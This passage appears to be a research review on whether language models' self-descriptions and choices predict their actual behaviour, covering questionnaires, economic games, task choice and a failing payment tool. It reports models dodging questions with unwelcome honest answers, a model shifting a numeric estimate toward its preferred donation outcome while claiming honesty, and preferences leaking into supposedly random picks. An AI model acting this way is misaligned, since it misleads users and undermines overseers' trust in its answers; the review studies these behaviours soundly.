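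The choice of judge can also make models' self-ratings look more valid than they are. For responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models, but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. Answer length and formatting did not explain the difference, which was only just significant (p = 0.04) even before any correction for the number of comparisons. Still, a researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness quite accurately.

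### Asking about the behaviour itself

In 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues, including most of the team from *The Personality Illusion*, argued that the earlier tests were unfairly hard. Those tests used broad traits, which predict specific acts poorly even in people, and put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

The new study used the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain specific actions. According to the theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The questions name the action and its setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In studies of people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

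Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models the same four kinds of task as before. Each questionnaire described one of two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game, and they measured how closely the model's behaviour then matched that policy. They ran both policies under 27 combinations of settings for each task. The average correlations within models were as follows.

| Task and self-rating | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
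|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card task (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the three tasks other than stereotyping, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average within a conversation, close to the human figure. The best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks.

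For most of the models, this link disappeared when the task came in a new conversation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The average for honesty also depended on a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B all had correlations above 0.85 on that task in separate conversations, while seven of the others had correlations of 0.15 or below.

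### The questionnaire as an instruction

A questionnaire about a policy can act as a hint to follow it. In the sycophancy dilemmas, the models gave way to the user 55% of the time without a questionnaire, 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after questions about independent judgement. In the card game, they turned over an average of 8.9 cards without a questionnaire, 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses, and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains.

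Answering even the Big Five Inventory, which mentions no policy, changed what the models did next. They then turned over 13.2 cards and gave way in only 17% of the dilemmas. A safety test that asks a model about sycophancy and then measures it in the same conversation could therefore make the model look much more independent than it will be with users.

The correlations within a conversation are also less informative than you would expect from the number of observations. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 and then judges independently 95% of the time, and rates its intention to defer at 3 and then defers 40% of the time. If all 27 combinations of settings give these results, the 54 observations produce a perfect correlation, but they amount to one comparison between two policies, repeated 27 times. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the observations formed two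 separate clusters like this for every task except the card game.

The same feature complicates the result for stereotyping. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as a sign that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias show more of it, as people sometimes do when they try to suppress a prejudice. But the models' word associations hardly changed between policies. A model that stereotyped equally in every run would produce a negative correlation just by endorsing the unbiased policy more than the other. The model would still have described itself inaccurately, but the correlation would not show that stronger intentions make the bias worse.

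### Do the new results explain the old ones?

Models' self-descriptions probably failed to predict their behaviour in earlier tests partly because the questions asked about broad traits. But answers to specific questions also failed to predict most models' behaviour in a new conversation, so switching questionnaires would not have changed the result of *The Personality Illusion*. The comparison within a conversation doesn't show how much specificity matters either, because the specific questions also stated the policy that the researchers then looked for. Researchers could test this by showing some models the policy without asking them to rate it. If their behaviour changed just as much, the ratings would add little.

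Random variation in the self-ratings also explains some of the earlier results. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the Big Five Inventory in a new conversation with the same settings, a model's openness scores in the two sessions were uncorrelated (0.01). Differences between runs that don't recur can't predict behaviour, and these were the only differences available when Han and colleagues tested each model on its own.

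But that is only part of the explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 character descriptions as personas, which raised the correlation between openness scores to 0.61. The Big Five scores still failed to predict behaviour, and no model regained a link between specific intentions and actions in separate conversations.

Timing also makes the comparison with people look less favourable. Many studies of human intentions measure the behaviour days or weeks later, when the person no longer has the questionnaire in front of them. For a model, the closest equivalent is a new conversation, where only honesty kept a substantial positive correlation.

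Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the one that describes itself as more cautious will act more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-ratings can help with this, but their evidence is thin. Models with higher average neuroticism did take fewer risks in the card game. However, openness was strongly related to stereotyping in the opposite direction from that expected in people, and most relations between models' average intentions and behaviour were not significant. With only 11 models, one or two unusual ones could produce or hide a relation. Contreras's comparison of 25 models is a better test, and the average correlation there was 0.09.

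## Do choices in one test carry over to other tasks and to real actions?

A model's choices might predict its other choices better than its self-descriptions do. Testing this is hard because researchers first have to work out why the model chose as it did.

In a two-player public goods game, a model and its partner might each get 10 tokens per round. Each token a player contributes returns 0.7 tokens to that player and gives the other player 0.6, so a player who contributes all 10 loses 3 tokens and gives the other player 6. If there is only one round, a selfish model contributes nothing. If there is a second round in which the partner copies the model's first contribution, a selfish model that plans ahead contributes all 10 tokens in round 1, because it loses 3 and then gains 6.

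A model that contributes nothing in round 1 may be selfish and looking only one round ahead. Or it may be selfish and good at planning, but wrongly predict that its partner will keep everything. The zero may also be noise, such as an arithmetic slip or an unlikely sampled token, from a model that would usually contribute.

High contributions are ambiguous too, because even a completely selfish player can do best by contributing. In a collective-risk dilemma, players may lose what they have kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. Suppose each player starts with 10 tokens, the threshold is 10, the partner gives 5, and falling short means a 90% chance of losing everything. A player who contributes nothing keeps 1 token on average, while one who contributes 5 keeps 5 for certain.

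### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their Preference-Behavior Model has one part for what a player values and another for how well it acts on those values. They applied it to three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

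The part about values assigns each outcome a utility:

U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10.

X is the model's own money, Y is the other player's and E is a benefit to the environment. m is the weight on money, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the other player, so a player with a = 0 is selfish and one with a = 0.5 treats both players equally. q is the weight on the gap between the players (a negative q means the player likes inequality), and e is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1, so they describe relative priorities.

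The other part turns utilities into choices. Its core is the Boltzmann choice rule, which extends the formula used for lotteries to any number of options. Each option's probability is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the option's value and β measures how closely the player follows those values. Abels and colleagues added lapses, which are occasional choices made at random. If a player lapses with probability ε and has n options, then

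P(option) = (1 − ε) × e^(βV) / (sum of e^(βV) over all options) + ε/n.

Suppose a player in the one-round game cares only about money, treats both players equally, and can contribute either all 10 tokens or none. Contributing raises the player's utility by (0.5 × −3 + 0.5 × 6)/10 = 0.15. With β = 10, the player contributes 82% of the time if there are no lapses and 79% of the time if the lapse rate ε is 10%. Contributing lowers a selfish player's utility by 0.3, so with the same β and ε that player contributes 9% of the time. A single contribution of zero is therefore weak evidence of selfishness, since a player who treats both equally also contributes nothing in about a fifth of games.

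For the games, the full model also allows for a tendency to discount later rounds, to look only one round ahead, or to repeat the previous action. The researchers estimated these tendencies together with the weights. They acknowledge that the estimates may not be unique, because selfishness and short planning can produce the same low contributions.

### From 220 menus to three dilemmas

Each model completed 15 choice instruments with 220 menus in total, where a menu is the set of options in one decision. Ten instruments came from earlier research, including the Social Value Orientation slider, and five were new. Some menus divided money between the model and a recipient, while others traded off the model's money against donating to an environmental cause or retiring European emission permits. No menu involved another player who could respond.

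The same models then played the public goods game, the collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool resource dilemma, in which two players draw on a shared stock that regrows but can collapse. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, each lasting one to five rounds, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure noise. The partner was a script, and the prompt included its rule, so a model didn't have to guess what the partner would do, though it might still ignore or misunderstand the rule.

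With no persona prompt, all three models split the weight on money about equally between themselves and the recipient in the battery, but the estimated share for the partner was close to zero in every game. In the one-round game above, the break-even share for a player who cares only about money is one-third, so the two estimates predict opposite choices. The environment also mattered much less in the games than in the battery, and inequality had little weight in either.

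Different weights can still lead to the same choices, so the researchers used the estimates from the battery to predict play in the final round of each game. Models had no later rounds to plan for, so a failure to plan far ahead could not explain a wrong prediction. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

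This is good evidence that the battery can't substitute for the games, but it doesn't settle which of them measures the models' real priorities. A model could reasonably treat the two differently, because the recipient in the menus has no other way to get money, while the partner in a game receives 10 tokens every round. The environment is also a named cause in the menus but a number in experimental units in the games. Each game had only one description, and changes of wording have substantially changed other models' answers.

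### What carried over between the games

Abels and colleagues tested whether choices in one game predict choices in another by giving the models 24 personas with different priorities. One cared only about its own money, for example, and another about equality and the environment. The comparisons below use 23 of the personas, because the other one cared about nothing in the game and so had no target weights.

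The estimated weights generally followed the instructions, correlating with the intended weights at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the battery. They matched exact priorities less closely. Personas meant to give money a weight of 1/3 or 1/2 had nearly identical average estimates in the games, 0.471 and 0.484. The persona meant to care only about the environment had an intended environmental weight of 1. Its estimated weight averaged 0.945 in the battery and 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. A researcher who had used only the battery would have expected this persona to protect the shared stock much more consistently than it did.

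The researchers then used everything they had estimated in one game to predict choices in another, without further fitting. They compared this transferred model's predictions with those of an ideal planner that knew the persona's intended priorities and almost never made a mistake. Across 18 combinations of language model, source game and destination game, the transferred model generally predicted the action taken at least as often as the ideal planner did. It did modestly worse when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma, and when using Muse's choices in that dilemma to predict its choices in the public goods game. On a score that also reflects how close the predicted probabilities were to the action taken, the transferred model did better in all 18 combinations.

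The ideal planner is a rather easy baseline to beat, because it gives almost no probability to anything except its preferred action. Comparing the estimated weights avoids this problem. For money and the environment, the weights from one game were usually closer to those from another game than to those from the battery. For the share given to the partner, the battery's weights matched a game's about as well as another game's did for Gemma and Qwen.

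Choices therefore do carry over between the games to some extent, but, as in the earlier persona studies, much of the agreement may come from the shared prompt. Unlike the menus, the games also all use actions from 0 to 10 and prompts that describe a community. A better test of the language models' defaults would be to fit the model to choices made without a persona in one game and use it to predict choices made without a persona in another.

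### Choosing a task and then doing it

None of the tokens in these games bought anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, wanted choices with a consequence for the model, so they had 20 models from ten companies pick a task and then perform it. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were three experiments:

- **Tedium:** the model chose between a list of items and another twice as long, then completed it. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors.
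- **Questions:** the model chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 real questions from the website Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions, written to match what models produce when they can write about anything.
- **Jobs:** the model chose between two work assignments from different sectors of the economy and began the one it preferred. The software cut it off after 300 tokens, which it had no way of knowing in advance.

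Models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. The models may instead have been avoiding errors, since they could make many in 160 temperature conversions but almost none in 160 joke acronyms. They also had to answer without showing any working. Testing them on a tedious task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying a list, would help separate the two explanations.

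Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked lowest. A model would typically choose its highest-ranked category over its lowest 97% of the time.

Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that, with other features held constant, models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time against one at the reference level. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, but the choices can't establish that motive. A model might equally avoid these questions because they are hard to answer well. The models also labelled the questions themselves, so a model that finds a question awkward might label it as unwelcome and avoid it for the same reason.

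### How similar were the models?

Wang and colleagues compared each pair of models by correlating the two models' rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 for the ten categories of question and 0.63 for individual questions. For jobs, it was 0.53 for the nine sectors and 0.46 for individual assignments. Professional and technical work generally ranked highest and real estate lowest.

The models agreed less when they had no options to choose from. Each model wrote 20 essays on any subject it liked, and another model classified 84% of all the essays as "contemplative". But when the models had free time with a command line and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

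The essays are some evidence that choices carry over, because the models preferred questions that would lead to the kind of text they wrote freely. But another model wrote those questions and people wrote the rest, so the models might have been responding to some other difference between the two sets. The sessions with tools suggest that the preference for reflective writing doesn't extend to everything a model does when it can choose freely.

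It is hard to say how closely these choices match stated preferences, because the study didn't ask the models to state preferences about the same tasks without doing them. It repeated an analysis by Mazeika and colleagues and also found that more capable models had firmer preferences and fewer circular ones. On the Quora questions, the frequency of cycles had a correlation of −0.67 with a general index of capability. Stated preferences and actual choices could both show these trends even if a model said it liked real estate and then always avoided it.

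Option order also still influenced choices when the models had to do the work. Between equally attractive options, six of the 20 models would choose the same position at least 76% of the time on the questions, and seven would on the jobs. The odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive jobs were 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the option listed second on the questions but first on the jobs. The researchers estimated this bias and removed it from their rankings, but not from their count of cycles. On the jobs, leaving out the seven models with a strong order bias weakened the relation between capability and cycles from a clear trend to a correlation of −0.25, which is compatible with no relation.

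### Sending money through a broken tool

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes a small exploratory experiment on persistence in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user asked the model to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, such as UNICEF or a political campaign. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how often the model tried before giving up, a measure that doesn't depend on the order of any options. They ran the test 50 times for each recipient.

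In one run, Opus tried three times to pay The Humane League, an animal charity, waiting longer after each failure. It then told the user that no money had left the wallet and asked whether to continue. In 68% of the runs where Gemini could choose the recipient, it kept trying until the software stopped it after 300 turns, by which point it had made about 149 attempts.

All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. In separate conversations, Betley and colleagues asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would like $10 to go to each recipient. The ratings correlated with the average number of attempts at 0.62 for Opus, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini. These figures are encouraging after the weak results for personality questionnaires, which asked about broad traits rather than specific recipients. But there were only about 15 recipients per model, so a correlation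 of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.81.

The researchers left out refusals to avoid confusing unwillingness with low effort. This makes the number of attempts easier to interpret but discards some of the clearest evidence of what a model won't do. GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs and the Trump campaign in 47, so its average for the Trump campaign comes from only three runs. Stopping Gemini at 300 turns also hid some of the differences between its favourite recipients.

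No real money could have moved in any of these runs. The models weren't told this, and nobody established whether they believed the wallet was real. The test therefore measures what a model does when a payment appears possible. Giving up early would be bad for a user with a real wallet, whether or not it is bad for the model.

### Preferences that show when nobody asks for them

The failed payments are an addition to a larger study of what Betley and colleagues call value leakage, in which a model's values influence an answer against the user's wishes. In one test, a user wants an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that will send a donation to a good cause if the estimate is below 40 million and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first worked out 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions and finally answered 36 million,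 while insisting that it was being honest. The researchers reverse the bet for the same question to measure how far the donation moves the estimates.

Another test compared what models said they liked with choices that were supposed to be random. Friends visiting Los Angeles asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. The model had rated all 100 activities, from whale watching to bear hunting, in separate conversations. The correlation between its ratings and how often it picked each activity was 0.81 for GPT-5.5, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the models had a coin-flipping tool, the correlations fell to about zero.

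A model might favour safe activities for the friends' sake rather than because of its own liking ratings. To check this, the researchers had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user, and controlled for those ratings. The correlation between liking and picks fell to 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8 it fell to 0.14, while the rating of what was good for the user still predicted its picks. Concern for the user fits Opus 4.8's picks better than liking does, but it can't fully explain the other two models' picks.

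### General principles and concrete cases

In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in concrete cases. In one comparison, described by Wang and colleagues, the model is first asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It is then told that it controls a trolley heading for five people and must decide whether to divert it, which would kill one person. In another version, diverting the trolley would kill two.

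Abels and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models' choices shift with how researchers ask for them. A model's general answer is therefore a poor guide to its answer in a concrete case, but the mismatch isn't necessarily hypocrisy. The trolley case adds facts that the principle leaves out, such as who has to act, and the version with two deaths changes the stakes. A person might accept a principle in general and still find that it gives the wrong answer in a particular case.

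Gu and colleagues count the answers to the concrete cases as revealed preferences, as Mahajan and colleagues did with the answers to their dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*. Wang and colleagues object that these answers have no consequences, so they are just more specific statements of preference. The studies discussed here use "revealed preferences" for quite different kinds of behaviour.

| Study | What the model does | What follows |
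|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Revisited* | Chooses an action in a described case | Nothing outside the story |
| Abels and colleagues | Contributes or withdraws tokens | Changes in a simulated game |
| Wang and colleagues | Picks a task by letter | The model has to start the task |
| Betley and colleagues (payments) | Retries or gives up | More tool calls, but no payment |

The last row is the only one in which nobody asks the model to express a preference. (Betley and colleagues don't describe persistence as a revealed preference, but it fits the economists' use of the term.)

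Wang and colleagues compare their design, in which the model has to do the task it chooses, to economic experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives participants a reason to choose honestly. The comparison depends on whether the model minds which task it does. A longer list takes a person more time and a model more tokens, and the researchers accept that they can't tell whether producing more tokens resembles effort for the model. They use "preference" only for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which doesn't require the model to mind. But unless the model minds, having to do the task can't guarantee an honest choice in the way that payment is supposed to for people.

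### Is effort better evidence than a letter?

How well a test result carries over depends on what a researcher wants to predict. If a company wants to know whether an assistant will try equally hard for different customers, counting its attempts for each customer is clearly better than asking it to choose between them, because the attempts are almost the same as the behaviour the company cares about.

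Effort is also imperfect evidence of a general disposition. A model might stop early because it suspects fraud, because the errors look permanent, or because it has learned to ask the user before trying again. Comparing recipients within one model controls for its general tendency to persist, but not for concerns that apply to only some recipients, such as whether paying a political party is legal. Opus and Gemini also tried hardest when they could choose the recipient, and less hard for the same recipients when the user named them. Betley and colleagues think that having a choice increased the models' persistence. If so, the number of attempts depends on whether the model could choose as well as on how much it likes the recipient.

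Actions can also be as sensitive to instructions as letter answers are. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to pick the best of several answers, all written by one model but labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, favoured answers labelled Claude Opus 3 over those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two sets of questions. An instruction to judge fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. A bias that an instruction can remove may still matter a great deal to users who don't know to give that instruction.

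There is also some evidence against a link between preferences and effort. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhou and Ackerman that used models' preferences as incentives to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. This doesn't directly contradict the payment results, because a model could retry more often for a charity it likes without being able or inclined to solve a harder problem for it.

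Task choice falls somewhere between a test answer and a real action. The choice has a consequence, but the model still gives it as a letter before doing any work, and the large position effects show that much of the letter test's weakness remains. A researcher could let the model start both tasks and switch between them freely, then measure how it divides its work. If that division matched the model's letters, ratings and persistence in separate conversations, without a persona prompt to cause the agreement, there would be much stronger evidence that all four reflect one disposition.
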